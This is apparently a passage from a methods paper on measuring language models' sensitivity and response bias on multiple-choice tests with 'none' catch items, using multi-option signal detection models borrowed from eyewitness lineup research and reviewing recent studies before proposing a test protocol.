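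Later evidence favours the independent rule. Meyer-Grant and Klauer (2022), in *Disentangling Different Aspects of Between-Item Similarity Unveils Evidence Against the Ensemble Model*, first re-examined the finding that witnesses tend to be more confident that the culprit is present when an obviously unsuitable face replaces a plausible filler. This had seemed to support the ensemble rule, because the culprit then stands out more. But the independent rule can predict the same result. Evidence for a filler who resembles the culprit tends to rise and fall with the evidence for the culprit, so it rarely passes the criterion unless the culprit's does too. Evidence for an unrelated face varies more independently, which gives the witness a separate chance to say "present".

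They then looked for a case in which the rules make opposite predictions. In an experiment they published in 2021, participants memorised portraits and later saw pairs of faces. Some pairs contained a memorised face and a new face that resembled a different memorised face. The independent rule predicts that this resemblance will make people say "present" more often, while the ensemble rule, with equal variances, predicts that they will say it less often because the memorised face stands out less. Participants said "present" more often, as the independent rule predicts.

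The independent rule also fitted the pooled responses better when the variances could differ, with a misfit score of 149 against 393 for the ensemble rule. Neither fitted well, since a correct model would usually score below about 28. Pooling responses from people with different parameters may explain some of the misfit, and an analysis that gave each person separate parameters also clearly favoured the independent rule. The experiment used only pairs of faces, so it can't show which rule people use with six faces.

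A tester can run the same experiment on a language model by replacing one wrong answer on an answerable item with a more tempting one. The table shows the predicted rates of "none" responses with two options and a sensitivity of 1.5. The tempting answer has average evidence of 1. The independent rule has a criterion of 1, and the ensemble rule requires the two options to differ by more than 1.

| Rule | "None" with an ordinary wrong answer | "None" with a tempting wrong answer |
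|---|---|---|
| Independent | 26% | 15% |
| Ensemble | 32% | 49% |

The tempting answer shouldn't be a near copy of the right one, because evidence for the two would then rise and fall together. The tester should also choose the tempting answer using replies from a separate run or another language model. Otherwise, an answer that looked tempting by chance could distort the comparison.

If a language model follows the ensemble rule, the detection model underestimates its sensitivity. Suppose the true sensitivity is 2 and the language model picks one of two options only when their evidence differs by more than 1. It will answer "none" on 52% of catch items and 22% of answerable ones. Fitting the detection model to these rates gives a criterion of 0.59 and a sensitivity of 1.09. The fitted detection model then predicts wrong picks on 15% of answerable items, but the true rate is under 2%.

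Yang, Burke and Healy (2025) explain in *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* that the culprit's presence raises the average evidence in the lineup, which makes the ensemble rule act roughly like a stricter criterion. If a responder used this rule on a multiple-choice test, the criterion estimated from catch items would be too low for the answerable items, and the analyst would mistake the extra caution on those items for poor sensitivity.

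### Options that affect one another

Even if a language model follows the independent rule, the evidence for different options may be correlated. For example, all the options may seem unconvincing in a question about a rare enzyme but plausible in one about a famous battle. Evidence is also correlated across the faces in a lineup, because they share features.

Positive correlation between the evidence for different options makes false answers rarer, because strong evidence tends to fall on the same few items instead of being spread over many. With four options, a criterion of 1 and independent evidence, a language model answers "none" on 50% of catch items. If the correlation between each pair of options is 0.5, it answers "none" on 63%, and an analyst who assumes independence estimates a criterion of 1.22.

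Correlation also makes the right answer easier to pick out, because whatever the options share cancels out when the language model compares them. *Enabling witnesses to actively explore faces and reinstate study-test pose* gives this as one reason lineups can produce better discrimination than showing a witness a single face. In the response table, correlation produces fewer wrong picks than the detection model predicts. An ensemble rule does too, so a test with a more tempting wrong answer can help distinguish the two.

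Yang and colleagues add a single parameter for the correlation between any two lineup members. A four-option test would then have nine parameters to estimate from the same 20 free proportions. They warn that adding every plausible complication at once would make the parameters hard to estimate and interpret.

Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues added an interaction term for the line-length task to account for a different kind of dependence, in which a strong option changes the average evidence for another. If the stimulus at the first location raises the evidence there by d, the average evidence at the second changes by ηd. A negative η means that the two locations compete, and the estimated η was negative for both observers who compared lines.

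For a multiple-choice test, the simplest extension adds ηd to the evidence for every wrong answer whenever the right answer is listed. Catch items have no right answer, so η doesn't affect them and the catch row still determines the criteria. The wrong picks on answerable items then provide information about η.

This term can also reproduce part of the ensemble rule. With m options, subtracting the average across options leaves the right answer with mean evidence d(1 − 1/m) and each wrong answer with −d/m. The ratio of the second to the first is −1/(m − 1), so η would be −1/3 with four options. The subtraction also makes the noise negatively correlated across options, which η alone doesn't capture. Sridharan and colleagues wrote the interaction equations only for two alternatives and left the extension to more alternatives and the proof of identifiability to future work.

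### A none option with its own appeal

In the detection model, "none" is the default response when no option passes its criterion. A printed none option also has a letter, a position in the list and a particular wording, and any of these may make a language model more or less likely to choose it.

Let b be the strength of the preference for the none option. Instead of saying "none" when every Wᵢ − cᵢ is below zero, the language model says it when every Wᵢ − cᵢ is below b. It therefore chooses option i when

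Wᵢ − cᵢ > b, and Wᵢ − cᵢ is larger than for any other option.

We can rewrite the first condition as Wᵢ − (cᵢ + b) > 0. Subtracting b from every option doesn't change which is largest. The language model therefore behaves exactly as if it had no preference for "none" and each criterion were cᵢ + b.

If all four criteria are 1, a preference of b = 0.5 raises the rate of "none" responses on catch items from 50% to 76%, and the analyst estimates each criterion as 1.5 instead of 1. The detection model still fits perfectly, so no fit test can detect the preference. The estimated differences between the criteria are still correct because b cancels.

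Published rates suggest that these preferences can be large. If the three remaining options had equal criteria, Tam and colleagues' rates for LLaMA 8B imply criteria of 0.48 with "None of the above" and 0.03 with "Answer not found", so changing the wording moved every criterion by about 0.45.

The effect of printing the option at all varies even more. On the three-answer lists in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's false-answer rates convert to criteria of 1.35 with a printed none option and 1.22 with the instruction alone. For Qwen3-8B, the criteria are 0.90 and −0.55. The difference in caution between the two language models is therefore 0.45 with the printed option and 1.77 with the instruction alone.

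To test for a position preference, the tester can put the "none" option in each of the five places equally often and fit the detection model separately for each place. If the average criterion is 1.4 when "none" comes last and 0.9 when it comes first, the language model favours "none" more in the last place than in the first, by 0.5 on the criterion scale. Shuffling the letters as well separates the effect of the place from the effect of the label.

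Allowing "none" only in the instructions avoids both preferences, but Qwen3-8B's results suggest that this can create a strong preference against declining. No format is neutral, so a tester should report the overall level of the criteria separately for each format and not treat it as a general property of the language model.

### Questions and wrong answers of unequal difficulty

An experimenter can show the same faint patch hundreds of times, but benchmark questions differ in difficulty. A language model may know one answer well and have no idea about the next, but using a single sensitivity for both assumes that the questions are equally hard.

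Suppose a language model has a sensitivity of 3 on half of the questions and 0 on the other half. Each question lists four options, and all the wrong answers are equally tempting. The table shows the single sensitivity that an analyst would calculate, at each of three criteria, from the rates at which the model answers "none".

| Criterion | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.79 |
| 1.2 | 1.30 |
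| 2.0 | 1.83 |

The language model has the same knowledge in every row, but its estimated sensitivity more than doubles as it becomes more cautious. Two language models with equal knowledge and different criteria would seem to differ in sensitivity. At a criterion of 1.2, the detection model predicts wrong picks on 20% of answerable items, but the true rate is 16%. With a few hundred questions, sampling error could easily hide a gap of this size.

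Educational testing has models for this situation. *A Signal Detection Model for Multiple-Choice Exams* presents one that treats each examinee as either knowing or not knowing each item, so the responses are a mixture of two kinds. The model also estimates how difficult each item is, how well it separates examinees who know the answer from those who don't, and how plausible each alternative is.

Other exam models take into account which wrong answer an examinee chose. *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions* describes a model in which an examinee either believes one of the alternatives is correct or is in a separate "don't know" state. Different wrong answers can attract examinees of different ability. Estimating several parameters for each item requires answers from many responders, so a tester would need results from many language models.

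With one language model, it's easier to sort the questions by difficulty first. The tester can ask each question without options and check whether the written answer is right, a format that Balepur and colleagues recommend for testing knowledge in general. The detection model can then have one sensitivity for questions the language model answered correctly and another for the rest. Questions such as "Which of these is best?" need their options, so the tester has to sort those another way.

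Wrong answers also differ in how tempting they are, which adds to the spread of the evidence. Sensitivity is measured in units of that spread, so a set with unevenly tempting wrong answers gives a lower sensitivity. Rotating the options keeps this variation from favouring one position but doesn't remove it.

The evidence for right answers may also vary more than the evidence for wrong ones, if some right answers are well known and others obscure. Studies of human memory often allow for this. *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* bases all its lineup models on a version with unequal variances, because that version describes laboratory memory tests well. However, Sridharan and colleagues cite work showing that the parameters are essentially unidentifiable if both the average and the variance of the evidence change with the strength of the target.

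### What noise means when replies don't vary

The detection model treats a response as partly random. A person may see a faint patch on one trial and miss it on the next. With deterministic decoding, a language model always picks the most probable next token, so in principle the same prompt gets the same answer. Any variation in the response table then comes from differences between questions.

Sensitivity can still be calculated, but it depends on the question set as well as the model. Suppose the model's internal score for the right answer is on average 3 units higher than its score for a wrong one. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 across questions, the sensitivity is 1.5. On a more varied set with a standard deviation of 3, it is 1.0, even though the average difference is the same. Sensitivities from different benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

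Repeating the same prompt doesn't make the estimate more precise, because the remaining uncertainty is about how the language model would respond to other questions of the same kind.

Many testers let the language model draw its answer at random according to the token probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, the draw is equivalent to adding a random number from an extreme value distribution to each option's score and choosing the largest total. *A Signal Detection Model for Multiple-Choice Exams* also develops a version with extreme value noise, because this noise simplifies the equations.

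The noise added by sampling lowers the estimated sensitivity, even when the language model's scores stay the same. In the example with an average advantage of 3 and a spread of 2, sensitivity falls from 1.5 under deterministic decoding to about 1.3 at temperature 1 and 0.9 at temperature 2, treating the combined noise as roughly normal. Comparisons between language models should therefore use the same decoding method for each model, ideally a deterministic one.

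If a language model reasons before it answers, random draws can also change its reasoning and therefore the scores. Asking each question several times then measures a real source of variation, as long as the tester still resamples whole questions.

### A criterion that changes from item to item

Human observers can't tell in advance how strong a target will be, but a test question reveals its subject before the language model processes the options. The model could therefore require more evidence for a medical question than for one about films, even if each prompt is sent in a separate call.

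Sridharan and colleagues note that ignoring variation in the criteria leads to underestimating sensitivity. If all four criteria rise and fall together from question to question, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the true sensitivity is 2, the calculation from rates of "none" gives about 1.4. A none option whose appeal varies from question to question has the same effect, because its appeal adds equally to every criterion.

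If the criterion depends on the subject, the tester can fit each subject separately and compare the results, but each subject needs its own catch items. If the variation has no visible cause, the tester can add a parameter for its size. The variation may be hard to distinguish from a correlation between options, though, because both make the options' evidence rise and fall together relative to the criteria.

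A difference between catch and answerable items is more serious, because the whole analysis takes its criteria from the catch items. Yang and colleagues raise this possibility for eyewitnesses, who usually see only one lineup each. In a language model test, a catch item might have fewer options or an odd replacement answer that makes the model respond more cautiously.

Suppose the true sensitivity is 1.5 and the criterion is 1 on answerable items but 1.5 on catch items. The analyst would estimate a sensitivity of about 2.25. The detection model would then predict wrong picks on only 7% of answerable items, when the real rate is 21%. An ensemble rule or correlated evidence has the opposite effect, producing fewer wrong picks than the model predicts.

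Catch items whose wrong answers are too easy to rule out also cause a surplus, so the tester should compare the answer lists of the two kinds of item before attributing the surplus to the criterion. It is best to match the two kinds in list length, wrong answers, prompt and worked examples.

### Refusals, misread replies and faulty questions

A lapse is a response that doesn't depend on the evidence. Sridharan and colleagues suggest a second stage in the detection model to account for lapses. If q is the share of trials with a lapse, then

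observed rate = (1 − q) × rate from the detection model + q × share of lapses giving that response.

Experimenters usually have to infer how often human observers lapse, but they can read a sample of a language model's replies and count most of the lapses directly.

When a model rarely chooses wrongly on catch items, even a few misread replies can noticeably change the estimated criterion. Suppose a language model wrongly chooses the first option, A, on 1% of catch items, and the scoring program misreads another 2% of all replies as "A". The recorded rate rises to about 3%, and the estimated criterion for the first position falls from roughly 2.3 to 1.9.

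Refusals need separate treatment because a language model might refuse a question for its subject, such as a dangerous virus, whether or not the right answer is listed. Counting such refusals as "none" would raise every criterion. If refusals are equally common on the catch and answerable versions of the same questions, the tester can leave those questions out of both. If they are more common on catch items, some may mean that no option is right, and leaving them out would make the language model seem more willing to answer than it is.

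Faulty questions affect results much as lapses do. Balepur and colleagues describe benchmark questions with wrong answer keys, missing context or no correct answer. One example, an MMLU question about the number of energy levels of a manganese nuclide, breaks the rule that exactly one option must be correct.

A faulty question, one with no correct option, should count as a catch item but gets counted as answerable. Suppose a language model has a sensitivity of 4 and a criterion of 1.5. If 5% of the questions counted as answerable are faulty, its estimated sensitivity falls to about 3.1. The estimate falls less for a weaker language model, which already chooses "none" on many good questions. Faulty questions can therefore make the best language models look closer in sensitivity than they are.

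The detection model also assumes that no item has two right answers. In research that Balepur and colleagues cite, people judged an answer marked wrong to be the most plausible one on more than 20% of commonsense questions. On such questions, a response scored as an error may be a sensible choice. Checking the questions before the test is better than adding a parameter for these errors afterwards.

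### Positions that the language model processes poorly

A language model may use the text in some positions less effectively than in others. This should count as low sensitivity, while a low tendency to choose a position should count as a high criterion. The detection model usually separates the two. For example, if the language model distinguishes right from wrong answers less well in the third position, it will get fewer hits there, but the number of false answers it gives there on catch items need not change.

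The separation can fail when most of the variation in evidence comes from the questions. Suppose all the evidence for answers in the third position shrinks to 60% of its usual size in a language model. The advantage of a right answer there falls from 1.5 to 0.9, but the spread across questions also falls, from 1 to 0.6, so the sensitivity is still 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

The criterion changes instead. If it stays at 1 on the original scale, it is 1/0.6, or 1.67, in units of the smaller spread, so the chance that a wrong answer in the third position passes it drops from 16% to about 5%. The analyst would report normal sensitivity and a bias against the third position, when the language model was making weaker use of the text.

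These figures are approximate because the options also compete with one another. Sridharan and colleagues point out that if the spread of the evidence differs between locations, dividing the evidence at each location by its standard deviation restores equal variance. But the analyst still needs a measure of the evidence itself to tell whether a high criterion reflects reluctance or a small spread.

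### Checking the assumptions with option probabilities

Some systems report the probability of each answer label, which gives the tester a more direct view. For each option, the tester can calculate

Lᵢ = ln P(option i) − ln P(none).

Suppose the probabilities are 0.50 for A, 0.10 for B, 0.05 each for C and D, and 0.30 for "none". Then L is 0.51 for A, −1.10 for B, and −1.79 for C and D. Under deterministic decoding, the language model chooses the option with the largest L if that value is positive, and otherwise chooses "none". This is the detection model's decision rule, with Lᵢ in place of Wᵢ − cᵢ. The units differ, but the tester can now see a value for every option on every question, including the options the language model didn't choose.

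These values allow several checks:

- To see whether right answers vary more than wrong ones, compare the standard deviation of L for the two groups in the same position.
- To detect weak processing of one position, compare the spread of L for the same answer texts as they move through the list.
- To detect competition, see whether L for a wrong answer falls when the right answer joins the list.
- To see whether the evidence is normally distributed, plot L for wrong answers on catch items. Two separate peaks for right answers would suggest a mixture of known and unknown questions.

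Every L on a question includes the same P(none), so the appeal of the none option affects them all. If P(none) varies from question to question, the L values for different options will be positively correlated even if the options don't affect one another. Subtracting one option's L from another's removes the shared term, but it also removes any change that affects all the options equally. If every wrong answer's L falls by the same amount when the right answer appears, the tester can't tell whether the right answer made the wrong answers less appealing or made "none" more appealing.

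The checks work only when the language model answers directly and the tester reads the probabilities where the answer label appears. After a long chain of reasoning, these probabilities often just reflect a conclusion the model has already written.

If a company doesn't share a language model's probabilities, a tester could instead ask the model to rate its confidence in each option. But the ratings may follow a different rule from the choices. Yang and colleagues cite a study suggesting that eyewitnesses may judge each face on its own when they identify someone, but compare the faces when they rate their confidence. A tester who uses ratings should first check that they predict the model's choices, including its choices of "none".

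## Testing whether bias can change while sensitivity stays fixed

A detection model can fit a response table well and still separate sensitivity from bias incorrectly. The most direct check is to change a responder's bias on purpose. If the model separates them correctly, the estimated criteria should move while the estimated sensitivities stay the same.

Psychologists test this in human observers by changing the payoffs or the share of trials that contain a signal. Both can shift the cutoff people use in memory tests, as *Contextual Information Allocation in Shared-State Cognitive Models* (2026) notes. Responders A and B from the yes/no example, who both had a sensitivity of 1.68, could be one observer before and after the experimenter starts paying more for hits. If that observer's false-alarm rate had risen to 30% instead of 48.5%, the estimated sensitivity would have gone up to 2.17.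 That would mean either that the money made the observer listen harder or that the detection model is wrong.

This test can catch errors that a fit test is likely to miss. For example, the language model with high sensitivity on half of the questions and zero sensitivity on the other half had an estimated sensitivity that rose with its criterion. A tester who changed the criterion on purpose would see this rise and know that a single sensitivity was not enough to describe the model.

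Three studies from 2026 applied tests of this kind to language models. Each estimated one sensitivity and one criterion for a two-way distinction. None used Sridharan and colleagues' detection model for several options with catch trials, so the studies support the multiple-choice method only indirectly.

### Temperature changes more than the criterion

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether the sampling temperature works like a payoff. Three small open models answered 8,000 factual questions in their own words at each of seven temperatures, which gave 168,000 answers. The models were Llama-3-8B, in its base and instruction-trained versions, and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

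A right answer counted as a signal trial and a wrong answer as a noise trial. The evidence was each answer's average log-probability per token. The language models never judged their own answers, so hits and false alarms came from cutoffs on this scale. A right answer above a given cutoff was a hit, and a wrong answer above it was a false alarm.

Cacioli measured sensitivity as the area under the curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate across all cutoffs. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has more evidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the evidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the results on trivia questions at the lowest and highest temperatures.

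| Language model | Area at 0.1 | Area at 2.0 | Criterion at 0.1 | Criterion at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.738 | 0.809 | −2.85 | −2.07 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.620 | 0.764 | −2.88 | −2.56 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.751 | 0.857 | −2.51 | −1.43 |

Before collecting the data, Cacioli set limits on how much the area could change and still count as constant, the widest being 0.016. Across both sets of questions, the area grew by 0.071 to 0.146, and the criterion moved as well. The area grew only because the higher temperature spread out the log-probabilities, which separated right answers from wrong ones more widely. The language models had not become more knowledgeable; Llama-3-8B-Base's accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 59.2% to 33.6% as the temperature rose.

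Temperature was a poor choice for this test because it changes the answer being scored. A language model might name Canberra as the capital of Australia at a temperature of 0.1 and Sydney at 2.0, which moves the question from the signal trials to the noise trials. In a listening experiment, changing the payoffs doesn't affect whether a tone is played. Cacioli pointed out this difference in advance, and the failed prediction is stronger evidence against using temperature to shift bias than against signal detection theory. In a multiple-choice test, the options stay the same at every temperature, but sampling noise would still affect sensitivity.

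The measured criterion may not reflect a decision either. The cutoffs stayed fixed while the temperature changed, so if a higher temperature made answers less probable in general, fewer would pass each cutoff and the measured criterion would be stricter.

Cacioli also tried prompts that encouraged liberal or conservative answering. The conservative prompt made Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse 10.6% of questions and Mistral 8.0%. The criterion changed by at most 0.11, while sensitivity fell by 0.11 to 0.25. Telling a language model to be careful can therefore change sensitivity more than the criterion, whereas this test requires the criterion to change while sensitivity stays fixed.

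The choice of wrong answers also greatly affected the measured sensitivity. When Cacioli compared the log-probabilities of correct answers with those of the language models' own mistakes, sensitivity was close to zero in most conditions. With randomly chosen wrong answers, it was between 1.7 and 3.4. A language model's own mistakes are phrases to which it assigns high probability even though they are false. Testers comparing conditions should therefore use the same wrong answers in all of them.

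### Right answers vary more than wrong ones

Using many cutoffs also let Cacioli check whether the evidence varied equally for right and wrong answers. Each cutoff gives a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F. If the evidence is normally distributed, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line. Its slope is the standard deviation for noise trials divided by the standard deviation for signal trials, so equal variances give a slope of 1.

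The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of language model, question set and temperature. Cacioli gives a range of 0.52 to 0.84, so the standard deviation of the evidence was between 1.2 and 1.9 times as large for right answers as for wrong ones. Studies of human recognition memory typically find a slope of about 0.80. The low slopes are consistent with the earlier suggestion that some right answers are well known and others obscure. For the instruction-trained models, the slopes also didn't match the ratios from a full fit, which suggests that the evidence wasn't quite normally distributed.

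As with the two error rates, unequal variance makes the result of the yes/no formula depend on bias. The area under the curve avoids this problem. Suppose the evidence on signal trials has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while the evidence on noise trials has the usual mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1.

| Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d from the yes/no formula | Area under the curve |
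|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 30.9% | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| 2.0 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 0.87 |

The formula gives a sensitivity gain of a third when only the criterion has moved. The area under the ROC curve doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on where the responder puts the criterion. A test of whether sensitivity stays fixed should therefore use graded evidence where possible, or a detection model that allows unequal variances.

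### Answer order and a stated base rate

Laubrock used manipulations that did not change the test material. Six open language models classified German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries as written by a human or an AI. Each model was tested in a base version and in versions with further training. AI texts counted as signal trials, and the evidence was the log-probability of the word for "AI" minus that of the word for "human".

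Laubrock changed which of the two answers the prompt named first. In other prompts, Laubrock added a sentence giving the share of AI texts in the study as 20%, 50% or 80%. The table gives the average size of the resulting changes, whatever their direction.

| Change to the prompt | Change in criterion | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Stated share raised from 20% to 80% | 1.19 | 0.14 |
| Order of the two answers | 0.78 | 0.16 |
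| A sentence about the share added | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Raising the stated share moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the language model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so the criterion could hardly move. The 95% interval for the change in sensitivity excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons, compared with about four expected by chance, but these changes had no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough in both conditions, the criterion shifted reliably in all 14 and sensitivity in only three.

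The separation therefore held approximately. Changes of 0.14 are small compared with the shifts in criterion, but not with the differences researchers want to measure. For example, further training lowered sensitivity by 0.34 on average. For this reason, Laubrock averaged sensitivity over both answer orders and compared versions of a language model only on identical prompts.

The stated share influenced answers strongly but unpredictably. An ideal observer who took it at face value would shift the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, between stated shares of 20% and 80%. The base versions shifted by 0.18 to 1.40. After further training, five of the six language models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93. The shift also depended on wording, with Gemma 3 4B shifting by 10.65 when the AI share came first in the sentence and by 5.61 when the human share did.

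### Why a criterion can't push sensitivity below chance

Several of Laubrock's language models had negative sensitivity. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments after further training. At that score, if we pick one human text and one AI text at random, the model's preference for "AI" is stronger for the human text about three times out of four.

Moving a criterion changes how many texts receive the answer "AI", but not which of two texts has more evidence for that answer. Likewise, in the yes/no equations, if d is positive, the hit rate is higher than the false-alarm rate at every criterion.

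That argument requires the evidence to have equal variance on signal and noise trials when sensitivity is calculated from a single hit rate and false-alarm rate. Suppose the evidence has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on noise trials, a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 on signal trials, and the criterion is −2. The hit rate is 95.2% and the false-alarm rate is 97.7%, so the formula gives a sensitivity of −0.33 even though signals produce more evidence on average. Laubrock avoided this problem by calculating sensitivity from the area under the curve.

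The newspaper texts did contain usable information, since simple classifiers trained on the language models' internal states separated human from AI segments with a median sensitivity of 2.66. But the models' answers relied on features that pointed to the wrong answer. Yes/no answers alone would often have hidden this, because in 23 of 36 conditions the language model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

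### Caution, a preference for "No", and steering

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues studied how 44 open language models decide whether an action is warranted. They begin with a pair of results from When2Call, a test of when a language model should call a tool such as a flight-status checker. The last three rows below are calculated from the published accuracies and criteria.

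| | gemma-2-9b | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Centred criterion | +0.76 | −0.64 |
| Calls the tool when it should | about 40% | about 86% |
| Calls the tool when it shouldn't | about 10% | about 58% |
| Sensitivity | about 1.0 | about 0.9 |

The two have almost the same accuracy and need opposite corrections. The first should call tools more often and the second less often.

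To compare criteria on a common scale, Dong and colleagues wrote 1,880 questions about everyday tools. One question is whether using a humidifier is a wise choice in a very dry room, and another is whether it is wise in a dangerously wet room. They used a rule to calculate how much closer to normal the tool would bring the room, on a scale from −3 to +3, and fitted a curve to each language model's rate of answering "Yes" against this score. The steepness of the curve measures sensitivity. The score at which the curve crosses 50% is the criterion, and a positive criterion means the model is reluctant to act.

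Most of the language models were reluctant, but they might simply prefer the word "No". Dong and colleagues therefore reversed the question for 16 of them, asking for example whether using the tool would be a mistake. In the reversed version, "No" means that the person should act. Caution raises the criterion under both wordings, while a preference for "No" raises it under the original wording and lowers it under the reversed one. Half the sum of the two criteria estimates caution, and half the difference estimates the preference for "No".

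| Language model | Criterion, original wording | Caution | Preference for "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +3.37 | +0.32 | +3.04 |
| gemma-2-27b | +2.50 | +2.80 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +2.04 | +0.58 |

GLM-4-32B and gemma-2-27b look equally cautious under the original wording. GLM-4-32B's apparent caution is mostly a preference for the word "No", while gemma-2-27b tends not to recommend the tool however the question is phrased. Four of the 16 models resembled GLM-4-32B, and the other twelve stayed cautious after the correction. A criterion estimated from catch items likewise includes any preference for the none option itself.

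Dong and colleagues then tried to move the criterion directly by steering, or adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a language model's internal activations while it runs. They found the pattern by comparing the activations behind "Yes" and "No" answers. On When2Call, steering moved the criterion towards acting in all five models, though further checks did not confirm the effect in two of them. In Mistral-Small-24B, the criterion fell from +0.39 to −0.13. But they considered only steering strengths that kept sensitivity within 25% of its original value, so this experiment isn't independent evidence that sensitivity stays fixed.

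In a second experiment, Dong and colleagues made the change permanent by training four language models to imitate their own steered copies on half of the tool questions. They then tested the trained models on the other half.

| Language model | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Criterion before | Criterion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | +2.33 | −2.11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | +1.88 | +0.86 |
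| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 | 0.35 | +2.17 | +0.30 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | +3.47 | +0.19 |

None of the changes in sensitivity was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that sensitivity stayed fixed. Mistral-24B's measured sensitivity fell by more than a quarter, though with a wide margin of error. A stricter test ruled out changes larger than 0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b but was inconclusive for the other two models.

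The best evidence comes from tests that the four models had not trained on. In all 23 usable pairings of a model and an outside test, the criterion moved towards acting. On the five tests with readable answer probabilities, the area under the curve changed by no more than about 0.01. Relying on a single pair of rates can be misleading. On QuestBench, one of those five tests, the yes/no formula gave Qwen3-8B a gain in sensitivity of 0.72, while the area fell by 0.012. The slope there was 1.42, so the evidence varied more on noise trials than on signal trials. Cacioli found the reverse, so a tester can't assume one variance ratio for every task.

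The number of choices can affect the criterion too. JEV, a commercial system that returns a probability instead of text, had a centred criterion of −1.15 on When2Call when it only judged whether to call a tool. When it could also ask a question or decline, the criterion was +0.02. A criterion measured with two responses may therefore be a poor predictor of the same system's behaviour with five.

### A moved criterion doesn't reveal its cause

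Even when only the criterion moves, the cause may be a change in the evidence. *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, by Witt, Taylor and colleagues, shows this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter when they point inwards.

In their simulation, observers judge whether a line is long (7 cm) or short (5 cm). The perceived length varies with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, and observers answer "long" when it exceeds 6 cm. Suppose outward tails add 0.8 cm to the perceived length of every line and inward tails subtract 0.8 cm.

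| Tails | "Long" for long lines | "Long" for short lines | Sensitivity | Centred criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outward | 93.3% | 43.4% | 1.67 | −0.67 |
| Inward | 56.6% | 6.7% | 1.67 | +0.67 |

The criterion moves by 1.33 even though the observers' rule never changes. If the lines looked the same and the observers instead moved their cutoff to 5.2 cm or 6.8 cm, all four percentages would be the same. Witt and colleagues list several published studies that took a change in the criterion as proof that perception had not changed.

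They allow one exception, when the noise trials contain no stimulus at all. An effect on perception can then change only the signal trials, so it appears in the sensitivity. Catch items don't meet this condition, because they still contain wrong answers. Anything that makes a right answer in the first position more convincing may do the same for a wrong one. In the detection model for several options, adding 0.5 to all the evidence at position 1 has exactly the same effect as lowering c₁ by 0.5, so no response table can distinguish the two.

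Laubrock swapped the internal states of a base model and its further-trained version at chosen places in the prompt. From the middle of the network onwards, swapping the states at the words of the text had little effect, while swapping those after the text transferred most of the difference in sensitivity between the two models. A similar experiment on multiple-choice questions could help show whether a position preference arises while a language model reads the options or when it chooses among them.

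### A protocol for multiple-choice tests

Nobody seems to have run this kind of test on multiple-choice questions with catch items. The protocol proposed below combines the manipulations above with the detection model of Sridharan and colleagues. Every condition uses the same questions in the same rotated orders, and each question has an answerable version and a catch version.

| Condition | Stated share of catch items | Points for a correct "none" | Place of the none option |
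|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 1 | last |
| Share | 50% | 1 | last |
| Payoff | 20% | 4 | last |
| Order | 20% | 1 | first |

A correct listed answer always earns one point, and any error earns nothing. Every prompt includes the sentences about the share and the points, and only their numbers change, because Laubrock found that just adding a sentence could change sensitivity. The actual mix of items can stay the same, as long as the language model answers each question in a separate call.

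We can work out how far an ideal responder's criteria should move. Write vᵢ for the points for a correct answer in position i and v₀ for the points for a correct "none". The formula for the best criterion then becomes

cᵢ = d/2 − ln(pᵢvᵢ/p₀v₀)/d

In the earlier example with a sensitivity of 1.5, raising the share of catch trials from 20% to 50% raised the best criterion from 0.75 to 1.67. Quadrupling the points for a correct "none" has the same effect. A language model may react much more or much less than this, as Laubrock's did. That would show only that the model isn't an ideal responder, and its bias could still change while its sensitivity stays fixed.

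Other researchers usually vary the penalty for a wrong answer instead. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t points for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) includes a penalty of 100 points, which puts that threshold at 99%. These rules don't suit a none option that means "no listed answer is correct", because abstaining scores the same whether or not the correct answer is listed.

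The payoff condition may not move the criteria. The penalties that Kim and Jung tried hardly affected false answers, and they cite an earlier study in which language models often failed to abstain even under high penalties. A tester can try a larger reward or a second wording. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) expresses the same 75% threshold in several ways, for example as a loss of 3 points for a wrong answer or as 0.75 points for "I don't know". If the criteria move under only one of two equivalent wordings, the language model is probably reacting to the phrasing rather than the payoff.

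The analysis then goes as follows:

1. Fit all four conditions together with four shared sensitivities and separate criteria for each condition, which takes 20 parameters.
2. Fit them again with everything free, which takes 32 parameters, and a third time with shared criteria and free sensitivities, which takes 20.
3. Check that the manipulations worked. The version with shared criteria should predict the answers to new questions clearly worse than the free version does.
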